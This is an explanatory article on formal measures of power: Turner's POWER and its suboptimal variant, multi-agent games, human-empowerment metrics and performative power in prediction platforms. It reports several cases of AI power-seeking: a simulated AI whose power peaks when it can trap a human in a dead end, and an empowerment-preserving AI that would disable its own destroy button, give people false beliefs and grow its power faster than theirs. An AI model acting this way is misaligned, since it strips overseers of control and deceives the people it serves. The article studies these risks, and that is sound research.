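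| What the agent knows | At the start | In the left branch | In the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The random agent behaves the same way whatever its goal is, so its average reward is 1/2 everywhere. The fixed program that always stays in Right also averages 1/2, for the same reason. At the second stage, the agent can choose the best of three outcomes, and the expected maximum of three uniform draws is 3/4. At the third stage, it can choose the best of five, which gives 5/6.

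The score at the starting state rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6, although the agent hasn't moved and nothing in the environment has changed. Ordinary POWER is 5/6 throughout. Turner and colleagues conclude that a limited agent can gain power by finding better policies or by moving to states where the policies it knows are worth more.

For the agent at the second stage, the ranking of the two branches also reverses. In the left branch it can choose between outcomes 1 and 2, which is worth 2/3. In the right branch it knows how to reach only outcome 5, which is worth 1/2. Ordinary POWER is still 2/3 for the left branch but 3/4 for the right, so moving right would improve the agent's position by that measure while reducing what it can actually achieve.

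The agent's behaviour changes in the same direction. At the second stage, it knows about three outcomes, two of them on the left, so it goes left for two thirds of goals. Once it knows about all five, it goes left for only two fifths. Someone who used ordinary POWER to predict the partly informed agent's first move would usually be wrong.

The number of actions matters only because it makes the two rare ones hard to find. With 1,000 actions in the right branch, an agent trying them at random would need about 500 attempts on average to find either one. The right branch's ordinary POWER would still be 3/4.

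#### Getting out of the box

After the 2020 talk, Rob Miles asked how an agent's power could ever change, since an agent in a box that can think of a good plan for getting out might already have the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this is a problem for any account based on optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its estimate of its own power to rise, because the estimate already includes whatever it expects to happen. But if the agent thinks escape is too hard and someone then lets it out, it will see itself as much more powerful.

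Suboptimal POWER gives this answer too. Suppose a prisoner is in a cell whose door opens when the right code is entered on a keypad. When γ is close to 1, ordinary POWER is at least as high inside the cell as outside, because one sequence of keys leads out and a short delay hardly counts. If a guard opens the door, the prisoner's ordinary POWER barely changes. But if the prisoner doesn't know the code, their suboptimal POWER is low until the guard opens the door and much higher afterwards.

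Turner and colleagues give physical restraint as an example of having little power. Ordinary POWER is low in this case only if the person has no way to get free. If there is a way that the person would never think of, only the suboptimal version of POWER is low.

#### What the change gives up

An extra option never lowers ordinary POWER, because an optimal agent can ignore it, but it can lower suboptimal POWER. Suppose a system misinterprets its instructions so badly that it always gets the lower of the two rewards in Right. It averages 1/3 there, compared with 1/2 in Stop, where it can't do anything wrong. The theorem that Right has at least as much POWER as Stop for most distributions therefore doesn't extend to every agent.

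The policy that pol returns also stays fixed while the agent carries it out. So a beginner who would improve quickly with practice gets the same score as one who would never improve, if both know the same policies now.

### Finding the right policies for a system

To calculate suboptimal POWER, we need to know what a system would do if it had each of many different goals. For some systems, it isn't clear what this means. At the 2020 talk, Daniel Filan pointed out that a learning algorithm takes a goal and a history and produces behaviour, but the trained agent it produces doesn't take a goal as an input. An agent that has learned to play an Atari game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but there is no obvious way to give it a different one. Turner replied that separating a person or program into a goal and an algorithm can be a useful abstraction even when it isn't literally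 true. He accepted that the problem would be serious for anyone who wanted to calculate the measure for a real agent.

We could avoid this problem by letting pol be the whole training process. For each reward function, we would train a new agent and record what it does. This is well defined, but it measures what the training process can produce, and the existing Atari agent is only one of its products. Turner and Tadepalli draw a related distinction, treating retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy.

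A system that accepts instructions comes closer to what the definition requires, because we can give it different goals and observe what it does. But pol represents what the system would do, so it doesn't distinguish between goals the system can't achieve and goals it won't pursue. Suppose two assistants both know the combination of a safe, and one refuses to open it. The one that refuses gets a lower suboptimal POWER, although in the ordinary sense it is just as able to open the safe. To count what it could do if it were willing, we would have to describe a system with different scruples, which would not be quite the same system.

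At the talk, Ben Pace also asked how to tell which policies a human or an AI system could find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Either limit affects the score. A person with an hour to think has more suboptimal POWER than the same person with a minute, so a score is meaningful only when given with the time allowed.

### Ability and ableness

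Philosophers who study power draw the same distinction in a different form. Peter Morriss separates ability from "ableness", which is ability plus the opportunity to use it. A pianist on a train with no piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, Dowding (2008) considers the distinction important for measuring what people are capable of.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes finer distinctions between powers. "She can understand French" may describe a competence. It describes a potentiality if we add "provided she takes classes", and an opportunity if we add "now that she's awake".

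Ordinary POWER combines opportunity with unlimited potentiality. It measures what someone could achieve from a given state if they had already learned everything about the environment. Suboptimal POWER combines opportunity with competence, so it is close to Morriss's ableness. Neither measures ability alone. According to the encyclopedia's entry on abilities, an ability is a power that relates an agent to an action. Ordinary POWER doesn't involve a particular agent, and suboptimal POWER does so only in one state at a time.

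This matters when we compare systems. In the left branch of the five-outcome environment, the half-informed agent and the fully informed one both score 2/3, because the half-informed agent lacks information only about the right branch. In the right branch, it scores 1/2 and the fully informed agent scores 3/4. To measure their ability separately from their opportunities, we would have to test them in several states and combine the results. Equal weights on the start and the two branches give about 0.64 for the half-informed agent and 0.75 for the fully informed one, but they would tie if all the weight were on the left branch.

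Dowding's remarks on fragility suggest why some such choice is unavoidable. We call an object fragile if it breaks easily at the temperatures where we usually handle it, but a scientific definition would have to state the temperature. Similarly, a statement about what a system can do should specify the range of situations it covers.

Menge argues in *The role of power in social explanation* that a general theory of power would have to identify a stable causal capacity that doesn't depend on particular social conditions, and that attempts to find one in the use of force, access to resources or collective acceptance all fail. He is writing about power in society, where much more depends on circumstances than in a six-state environment. But if he is right, an average over test situations summarises how a system did in those situations and doesn't guarantee how it would do elsewhere.

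#### Resources and rules

Morriss would probably have been suspicious of the position reading. He argued that it is a mistake, the "vehicle fallacy", to reduce power to the resources that someone uses to exercise it. By this standard, a measure that gives the same score to everyone with the same body and bank balance is measuring their resources rather than their power.

Dowding replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources relationally. The power of a sum of money, for example, depends on how the rest of the money is distributed. POWER is relational in much the same way. A key adds to it only if it opens a door, and how much it adds depends on which doors it opens and where they lead. POWER leaves out the relation between the key and the person holding it, who may not know which door it fits.

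The position reading also has a precedent. Dowding mentions Braham and Holler's argument that power is contained in the "game form", the rules of a game without anyone's preferences. A Markov decision process without a reward function is the same idea for a single player.

### Comparing states, systems and behaviour

Ordinary POWER is suited to comparing states. When we ask what an agent would lose if a door closed behind it, or what difference a new permission makes, we usually don't want the answer to depend on the current agent's skill, because another agent may take its place or it may learn.

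The POWER of a state also sets a limit for every system in that state. For every goal, the policy a system finds can be worth at most as much as the optimal one, so the system's suboptimal POWER can't exceed the POWER of its state. If POWER is low, even a system far more capable than its designers can't achieve much on average over D. This limit is useful when nobody knows a system's abilities, but it depends on the model of the environment. If the modeller has overlooked a way out, as most people would overlook the twitches that incapacitate soldiers, the true limit may be much higher. Even when the average is low, a system could also succeed completely at one particular goal.

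The limit is a poor guide to whether a change of state helps a particular system. Moving the half-informed agent from the left branch to the right raises the limit from 2/3 to 3/4 but lowers what the agent can achieve from 2/3 to 1/2.

To compare systems, we need to measure their suboptimal POWER in the same state and with the same goals, discount rate and time to think. Under these conditions, the clever robot from the beginning does score higher than the clumsy one. But the ranking of two systems may still depend on D, because skill is often specific. *Three Notions of "Power"* notes that money can buy many things, but the ability to immunise people against smallpox can't easily be turned into the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If one system is good at medicine and another at mathematics, which has more suboptimal POWER depends on how D weights medical and mathematical goals.

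#### A penalty for gaining power

The choice between the two readings can affect a system's behaviour if its designers build the measure into its reward. Turner's dissertation introduces attainable utility preservation, a method that rewards an agent for completing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. A commenter on the 2020 talk described the current version as a penalty based on how well "a maximizer that takes my place" would do after each action, which is the position reading. The commenter suggested that the penalty could instead be based on how well the agent itself expects to do.

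Suppose that an agent is ten steps away from a button that would make it omnipotent. Its average reward per step is 1/2 without the button and close to 1 with it, and γ is 0.99. A maximiser that took over now would walk straight to the button, so the average optimal value is already about 0.952. If the agent takes one step closer, the average rises to 0.957. A penalty on this increase would be tiny, and the penalties over the whole walk would add up to only about 0.05, because the average was already close to 1 at the start.

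Now suppose the agent estimates its own average. While it stays where it is, it may expect never to press the button, which gives an average of 1/2. If it decides to take one step, it has reason to think it would take the other nine too, and its expected average rises to 0.957. The first step therefore carries a penalty of more than 0.4. The commenter noted that this scheme has a gap when the first step towards the button is also a step towards the agent's actual task. Taking that step is then only weak evidence that the agent will go on, so the penalty may stay small.

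#### Predicting behaviour

Both versions of POWER average over goals that a system might have, so neither describes what the system will do. That depends on the goal it actually has, if it has one. Optimality probability and the retargetability results are closer to predictions, but they also describe collections of goals or parameters, and a particular system may be an exception.

What a system knows also matters. In the AXRP interview, Turner said that an agent won't seek power if plans for doing so are not "cognitively accessible" to it. An agent that doesn't know how to reach the more powerful outcomes will choose among those it knows how to reach. This is why the half-informed agent in the five-outcome environment usually goes left. A system's behaviour can therefore change a great deal as it learns, even if its goal and environment stay the same.

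Turner said in the same interview that the 2021 paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of the real-world risk from AI, because it is about optimal policies and agents that observe everything. He has since become more critical, and on his website he calls the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and recommends the retargetability paper as a better way to explain concerns about power-seeking to other machine learning researchers. His criticism applies to using the theory to predict what trained systems will do and does not affect the comparison of positions, which is about the best available policy.

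## POWER when other agents share the environment

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker. If other people or machines share the environment, the model includes their behaviour in the transition probabilities. An agent's POWER can therefore change because somebody else starts to behave differently, even if the agent hasn't moved and can still take the same actions.

Suppose two agents, A and B, are both in Right. Right has room for both, but Twin has room for only one. B moves first, and whoever enters Twin stays there. Each agent cares only about which room it ends up in itself, and its rewards for the two rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A's POWER then depends on B's policy:

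- If B always stays in Right, A can have either room, and its POWER is 2/3.
- If B always takes Twin, A has to stay where it is, and its POWER is 1/2.
- If B tosses a coin, A can get into Twin half the time, and its POWER is 7/12, or about 0.583.

A's position, in the sense that matters for POWER, therefore includes what B is going to do.

The single-agent formula can handle the coin toss, because the chance of getting into Twin is the same whatever A wants, but not a B whose choices are related to A's goal. Suppose B takes Twin whenever B prefers it to Right, which happens half the time.

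| B's preference between the rooms | A's average reward |
|---|---|
| Always the opposite of A's | 0.667 |
| Unrelated to A's | 0.583 |
| Always the same as A's | 0.500 |

To calculate A's prospects, we need to know how the agents' goals are related as well as how B behaves on average. When the two agents have the same preference, Twin is full exactly when A wants it. If we knew only that B takes Twin half the time, we would miss this and calculate 0.583 in every row.

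### POWER in games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 forum post by Stavrianos on research that Turner supervised, uses Bayesian games to handle this. In a Bayesian game, each player privately learns its own goal, and everyone knows how likely each combination of goals is. The players then act at the same time, and each player's reward can depend on what everyone does.

Stavrianos defines a player's POWER with the other players' strategies held fixed. For each goal the player might have, the definition takes the highest expected reward any action can get against those strategies, then averages these rewards over the goals. The player can also use its own goal to infer what the others probably want, so the definition covers cases like the last row of the table.

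In the comments, Turner said he had first thought of power as the ability to achieve your goals despite everyone else's best efforts to stop you. On that view, A would have a POWER of only 1/2 even if B never went near Twin. Holding the actual strategies fixed avoids this, but a commenter pointed out that someone then has to work out those strategies.

#### When one player's gain is another's loss

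In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The main theorem is that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy.

For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins match, the other player gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing.

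| Matcher shows heads | Other player shows heads | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% of the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the matcher always wins. But the other player could win every time by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1. The players can't both win, but each could win if the other kept the same strategy.

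A player's POWER is at least the reward it expects, because it can always keep its current strategy. The expected rewards add up to the constant, so the POWER values add up to at least the constant. The two sums are equal only if every player is doing as well as it can for each of its goals.

The matcher becomes less predictable between the last two rows, which lowers the other player's POWER from 0.8 to 0.5 but doesn't change the matcher's. Stavrianos describes the same general effect, in which playing better leaves your own POWER unchanged and lowers your opponents'. So POWER still doesn't measure a player's own skill, but it now depends on the skill of the other players.

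The commenter found the theorem fairly obvious. Turner replied that he had expected the sum to be constant however badly people played, and was surprised to learn otherwise.

#### When players want the same outcome

Stavrianos suggests a broader principle of "power-scarcity": one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. The theorem supports this only for players with completely opposed interests. If all players instead receive identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that their combined POWER is as high as any strategies could make it.

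Under some strategies, agents who want exactly the same thing each have less POWER than they could. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet at a good café, 0.5 if they meet at a mediocre one, and nothing if they miss each other. If both always go to the mediocre café, neither can do better by going elsewhere alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Each has a POWER of 0.5, but it could be 1 if they also had a way to coordinate on the good café.

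A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, describes a more general relationship between scarcity and how well the players' goals agree, with opposed and identical interests as the two extremes. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### A human and an AI on a grid

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied some of these intermediate cases by simulation. They placed two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, and calculated POWER for each in every combination of positions. The procedure has four steps:

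1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. Train the human to do as well as possible while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze the human's policy and train the AI to do as well as possible against it.
4. Let both agents follow these policies, and average each one's rescaled future reward over many pairs of reward functions.

The human learns a policy beside a randomly moving AI and never adapts it to the trained AI. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed, and it avoids having to choose among several possible equilibria. It also makes the human's score a kind of suboptimal POWER, because the human's policy may no longer be the best one once the AI is trained.

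The first experiment used a 3 × 3 grid on which the agents could pass through each other. When both agents had the same reward function, they had identical POWER in every position. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914). An AI with the same goal could use the central position on the human's behalf better than the human could.

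When the two agents' reward functions were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between their POWER values. That correlation rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, although the 0.2 figure depends heavily on how one mixes related and unrelated goals.

The larger experiment used a maze with 31 open cells and two agents with unrelated goals. In one version the agents could share a cell, and in the other they couldn't, so one could block the other's way. The table shows the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all their joint positions.

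| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

With γ at 0.1, blocking made the conflict milder. The agents restricted each other when they were adjacent, so both had more POWER when they kept apart. With γ at 0.99, blocking made the conflict worse, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER was highest in positions where it could do this, and the human's was low there. Harris and simonsdsuo tried other discount rates and noticed that the advantage of trapping the human appeared quite suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they describe this as anecdotal and don't show the data.

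Agents with unrelated goals were in conflict even when they could walk through each other, partly because of how the rewards were defined. Each joint position had its own independent reward, so the human's reward depended on where the AI was as well as where the human was.

In a smaller case, the human can move to either of two cells. If the AI can't move, the human chooses between two joint positions, and the expected reward is 2/3. If the AI will move to one of two cells for reasons unrelated to the human's goal, each of the human's choices yields the average of two rewards, and the better choice is worth only about 0.617 on average. The human does better when the AI has fewer available moves.

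If each agent had cared only about its own cell, then when the agents could share cells, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlation would have been zero. The AI would also have had much less to gain from trapping the human. The simulations show that conflict can arise without opposed goals, but not that unrelated goals always lead to conflict. They cover only two small grids, though Harris has released the software, POWERplay, so others can try different environments and rewards.

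### Power to and power over

POWER measures an agent's power to achieve goals, not its power over other agents. In the example with two rooms, B has the first choice, so its POWER is 2/3, the same as if A didn't exist. But B can also reduce A's POWER from 2/3 to 1/2 by taking Twin. This ability is a form of power over A, and B's POWER doesn't reflect it.

Control over others adds to an agent's POWER only if it helps with goals in D. If some of B's goals concerned where A ends up, being able to keep A out of Twin would raise B's POWER. The AI in the maze had goals of this kind. A firm's influence on its users could add to the firm's POWER if it helped the firm achieve its goals, but the size of that influence is a separate quantity from POWER.

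Stavrianos's definition also leaves out influencing people by visibly committing to an action. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. Turner acknowledges that this is a kind of power, but the definition doesn't count it because it holds the other driver's strategy fixed, whatever the first driver does.

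One agent can have high POWER without another having low POWER. If Twin had room for both agents, each would have a POWER of 2/3. If there were no way across, building a bridge would raise both from 1/2 to 2/3. Conflict arises when the agents need something only one of them can have, or when one has a reason to interfere with the other. Even in the maze, the correlations were well short of −1.

Turner and colleagues leave their conjecture about accumulating resources unproven, and they say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others. They mention earlier experiments in which agents that minimised a human's empowerment behaved like adversaries and agents that maximised it were helpful. Those agents targeted the human's empowerment directly, so the experiments don't show what happens to people as a side effect when an agent pursues something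 else.

### Measuring what people can achieve

If an AI system's own POWER doesn't tell us what happens to people, we can measure people's power directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should try to increase such a measure. The system doesn't try to learn what any particular person wants. It considers many possible goals, each a set of states the person might like to bring about, and estimates the person's chance of achieving each one. The person's power, in bits, is

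log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)².

Someone who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable options, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth 0 bits.

This measure also depends on what other agents do. In the two-room example, A's goals are to end up in Right and to end up in Twin. If A makes no mistakes, it has 1 bit when B stays out of Twin, 0 bits when B always takes Twin, and about 0.32 bits when B tosses a coin to decide whether to take it.

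#### People who make mistakes

Where POWER assumes optimal choices, Heitzig and Potham use a model of how people actually choose:

- Some of the time, a person acts out of habit or follows a social norm.
- Otherwise, they tend to choose actions that look better to them, but not always.
- They have fixed beliefs about how other people will behave, and these may be wrong.
- They expect the AI system to do whatever is worst for them, unless it has committed itself not to.

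The last assumption is meant to give the system a reason to make its behaviour predictable, for example by labelling its buttons, not to be realistic. When the system estimates the person's actual chances, it uses its own real policy and averages over what other people might want and do. It therefore accounts for how a person's excessive pessimism affects their actions, without assuming that the pessimism is correct.

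Extra options can reduce a person's power when the measure accounts for their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu on which each item serves a different goal, and the person picks the right item more often than any other but sometimes makes mistakes. At one level of accuracy, the person's power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 items, when they get what they want about 53% of the time. With 100 items, they succeed only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.2 bits to 6.6 because it doesn't account for such mistakes, and POWER under independent uniform rewards would also rise.

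Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of the formula from explicit axioms and drop the worst-case assumption. They take the model of human behaviour as given, so it can include habits, norms and adaptation to what the AI system has done in the past. The resulting numbers are only as accurate as that model, and they warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate picture of people and lead to "wishful thinking".

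#### More than one person

Simply adding up everyone's bits would allow the system to give one person a great deal of power at another's expense. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine them as follows:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × that person's bits).

ξ determines how much extra weight the formula gives to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, their combined power is about −0.09, even though the total is still 4 bits. If A and B are people and B always takes Twin, their combined power is about −0.58. Making room for both in Twin would raise it to 0, so the system would have a reason to do that.

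In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham also tested the idea in a small simulated grid. A locked door separated a person from their destination, which the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. This proof of concept had only one person, so it didn't test how the robot would handle conflicts between people.

An AI system that protects human power still has some reasons to seek power or resist control. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make their goals harder to achieve. It could also make discoveries that only it can understand, so that its power grows faster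 than people's. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this last case is a problem if people's power is also growing.

They did not investigate people's ability to influence what others can achieve. In the two-room example, B has 1 bit whether or not it can keep A out of Twin. The combined score falls when B actually takes Twin, but neither B's individual score nor its POWER reflects that A's prospects depend on B's choice.

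## Performative power: how far a predictor can move people

Performative power (PP) is the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that a firm could cause by changing its predictor, the model it uses to score, rank or classify people or content. PP directly measures the kind of influence over others that B's POWER leaves out.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can change what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert when an accident has partly blocked the main road. A navigation system predicts that a small country road will be faster. If many drivers respond by taking that road, it fills up and the prediction turns out wrong. Other predictions make themselves more likely to come true. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely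 to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that statistics and economic theory alone could never make economic forecasting work, because an influential forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast produces exactly the outcome it predicts.

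Machine learning researchers long ignored the issue because the field's standard theory assumes that a model doesn't affect the data it will be used on. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption and named the resulting problem "performative prediction".

For example, suppose a video platform predicts what share of its visitors will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. If it predicts a share p, the share who watch is 0.2 + 0.5p. The platform starts by predicting 20%, and 30% watch. It retrains on this result and predicts 30%, and 35% watch. If it keeps retraining, its predictions approach 40%, the only prediction that comes true.

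Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) has a suitable shape. Without these conditions, retraining may not converge.

A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose the platform's loss for each visitor is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 if the visitor watches and 0 if not. The average loss is then 0.20 + 0.1p.

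| Prediction p | Share who watch | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 (stable) | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The platform's loss is lowest when it predicts that nobody will watch. This prediction hides the video, so only a fifth of visitors watch it, and their behaviour is easier to predict than when two fifths do. This model is "performatively optimal", meaning it has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, but it isn't stable, because retraining would raise its prediction to 0.2.

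### Learning and steering

The platform has two ways to reduce its loss, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, separate as follows:

loss after deployment = loss on existing data + change in loss because people respond.

The firm can reduce the first term by learning, which means fitting the data it already has, and the second by steering, which means moving people towards data it prefers. If 40% of visitors currently watch the video, a prediction of 0 has a loss of 0.40 on the existing data, compared with 0.24 for a prediction of 0.4. But deploying the prediction of 0 changes what visitors do and lowers its loss from 0.40 to 0.20, so it ends up with the lower loss.

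Steering can serve aims other than accuracy. Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, whose audiences are easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to keep people watching. A firm can learn from historical records alone, but to steer well it also has to know how people would respond to a different model, which it can find out by running experiments or modelling their behaviour.

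### The definition of performative power

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define this as

PP = the supremum, over all f in F, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

F is the set of changes the firm could make to its predictor at a given time. z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is the data that person would have if the firm made change f. The function dist measures the distance between two data points, and E is the expected value over any randomness. The supremum is the largest value or, if no value is the largest, the upper limit that the values approach.

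Suppose a video platform has four viewers, and we measure how many minutes each spends watching news videos per day. The platform could promote news to everyone (change A), or promote it to the first two viewers and hide it from the other two (change B).

| Viewer | Now | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
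| Average minutes | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Average distance from now | | 10 | 20 |

If the platform can make either change, its PP is 20 minutes. Change B moves every viewer by 20 minutes but leaves the average at 25, so a comparison of averages would show no effect.

Someone has to make three choices before PP has a value:

- **The population.** Hardt and colleagues point out that the same platform has power over viewers, who tend to follow its recommendations, and over creators, who may change the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher. These are different quantities.
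- **The set of changes.** If the platform in the table could not treat viewers differently, only change A would remain and PP would fall to 10. Adding changes to the set can never lower PP.
- **The data and the distance.** An investigator who cares about the burden on creators can measure distance by what it costs them to adapt. One who cares about viewers might use a distance that reflects harm to viewers. Even the unit matters, since 20 minutes is a third of an hour.

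PP also depends on what people currently do. In the earlier example, 40% of visitors watch the video when the platform predicts 0.4. If higher predictions only add viewers, raising the prediction to 1 would change what 30 visitors in 100 do, so PP is 0.3. If the prediction were already 1, lowering it to 0 would change what 50 in 100 do, and PP would be 0.5.

Hardt and colleagues developed performative power with competition law in mind. Economists often measure market power by how far a firm can raise its price above its costs, or by its share of the market. Both measures are awkward to apply to a free service that connects viewers, creators and advertisers, because the competitive price and the limits of the market are hard to determine. Measuring performative power doesn't require a price or a market boundary, or knowledge of what the firm wants and whether it is succeeding.

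### How power limits the gain from steering

If a firm can hardly move people, it has little to gain from trying. Hardt and colleagues turn this into a bound. Train one model on data from any earlier deployment, ignoring how people will respond, and compare it with the performatively optimal model. After deployment,

loss of the trained model ≤ loss of the optimal model + 4 × L × PP.

L says how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data: moving a data point by a distance d changes the loss by at most L × d. PP here covers every model the firm could deploy and all the data that enter the loss. The proof has four steps:

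1. Every available model would leave people's data within an average distance of PP from where they are now. The data produced by any two models are therefore at most 2 × PP apart.
2. When the firm deploys the trained model, the data move from the training data to whatever this model produces. Its loss rises by at most L × 2PP.
3. On the training data, the trained model does at least as well as the optimal one. The optimal model's loss there is at most L × 2PP higher than on the data it would produce itself.
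4. Adding the two differences gives 4 × L × PP.

If the training data come from the model currently in use, each of the two moves covers a distance of at most PP, and the factor falls to 2.

The bound can be very loose. In the video example L is 1, so with PP at 0.3 the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because squared error can't exceed 1 here. For a model trained on current data the bound is 0.6, but the actual difference in loss between predicting 0.4 and predicting 0 is only 0.04. If visitors responded a hundredth as strongly, PP would be 0.003 and the first bound would be 0.012, so the platform could safely ignore steering.

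The bound is also only an upper limit on what a firm can gain from steering. A firm with low PP can't gain much, but high PP doesn't guarantee a large gain, for example if all the behaviour the firm could bring about is equally easy to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a firm without performative power to a "price taker" in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

### Alternatives and competition

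Hardt and colleagues study what limits performative power using a model in which people deliberately adapt to a predictor. Each person weighs the benefit of a favourable decision against the effort or expense of changing their data to get it.

Suppose promotion on a video platform is worth €500 to a creator, who could get €200 worth of benefit elsewhere. The surplus is €300, and the creator will spend up to that amount to be eligible for promotion. Her videos are naturally ten minutes long, and every minute longer or shorter costs her €100. If the platform promotes 13-minute videos, she will make them. If it then switches to promoting seven-minute videos, she will make those, a change of six minutes. In general,

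PP ≤ 2 × K × surplus,

where K is the greatest distance people can move per unit of cost. The factor of 2 is there because people may already have moved as far as they are willing to go in one direction, and may then move equally far in the other.

A monopoly therefore has no performative power in this model if its service is no better than the alternatives. A monopoly with a large surplus may also fall short of the limit. For example, if the platform promotes only 13-minute videos, a creator whose videos naturally last 20 minutes won't bother to adapt. A platform that can set a separate rule for each creator can get each one to change as much as they are willing to, so personalisation maximises its performative power.

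The limit depends on people weighing costs and benefits correctly. Hardt and colleagues note that platforms also get power from addiction and from how choices are presented. Measured PP would include these effects, but the formula does not.

#### Who pays for steering

The example of a lender illustrates what a firm with power over applicants might do. Half of applicants with a natural credit score of 600 repay, and the proportion rises with the score. The lender wants to accept everyone above 600. A loan is worth €300 more to an applicant than the best alternative. Raising a score by one point costs the applicant €10 but doesn't make them any more likely to repay.

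If the lender learns from data collected before anyone adapted, it sets the threshold at 600. Applicants with natural scores between 570 and 600 then raise their scores and get loans too. A lender that anticipates this sets the threshold at 630, so that exactly the people with natural scores of 600 or more pass, as it wanted. But an applicant with a natural score of 610 has to spend €200 to reach the threshold, and one at exactly 600 spends the entire surplus of €300. Hardt and colleagues show that the difference between the two thresholds grows with the surplus, so in this model the burden on applicants grows as the firm gains more from steering.

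#### Two firms

Hardt and colleagues then add a second firm that offers an identical service. Each firm sets a single threshold on a one-dimensional score, and everyone goes to the firm whose threshold is easier to meet, or picks at random if the thresholds are equal. A firm gains from accepting a good applicant and loses the same amount from accepting a bad one. At a symmetric equilibrium, where both firms set the same threshold, half of the people they accept are good, so neither makes a profit.

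Each firm's performative power is then zero. If one firm raised its threshold, all its applicants would go to the other firm and keep their current scores. If it lowered its threshold, it would attract everyone, including many bad applicants, and lose money. Hardt and colleagues allow only changes that don't lose money, and none of those would change any applicant's score.

This resembles Joseph Bertrand's classic result about prices, in which competition between two sellers of the same product is enough to eliminate all profit. But the theorem holds only if loss-making changes are excluded. A firm willing to lose money could lower its threshold and people would change their scores in response, so its PP would be positive. The theorem also requires that people can switch firms freely, and it covers only one-dimensional scores.

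Even when both firms have zero performative power, applicants are under pressure, and many still work to reach the common threshold. Neither firm can change applicants' behavior by acting alone, but if the two agreed to raise their thresholds, applicants would have no other firm to turn to.

In another of the paper's models, people pick one of several firms at random without comparing offers. With ten firms, each has at most a tenth of a monopoly's PP. Competition therefore reduces PP gradually when people don't compare offers, but two firms can be enough to remove it entirely if everyone takes the better offer. As the number of firms in the random-choice model grows, the firms end up at a performatively stable model, where they have nothing to gain from steering people. If all the firms colluded, they would regain the monopoly's power and choose the performatively optimal model.

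### An estimate from search advertising

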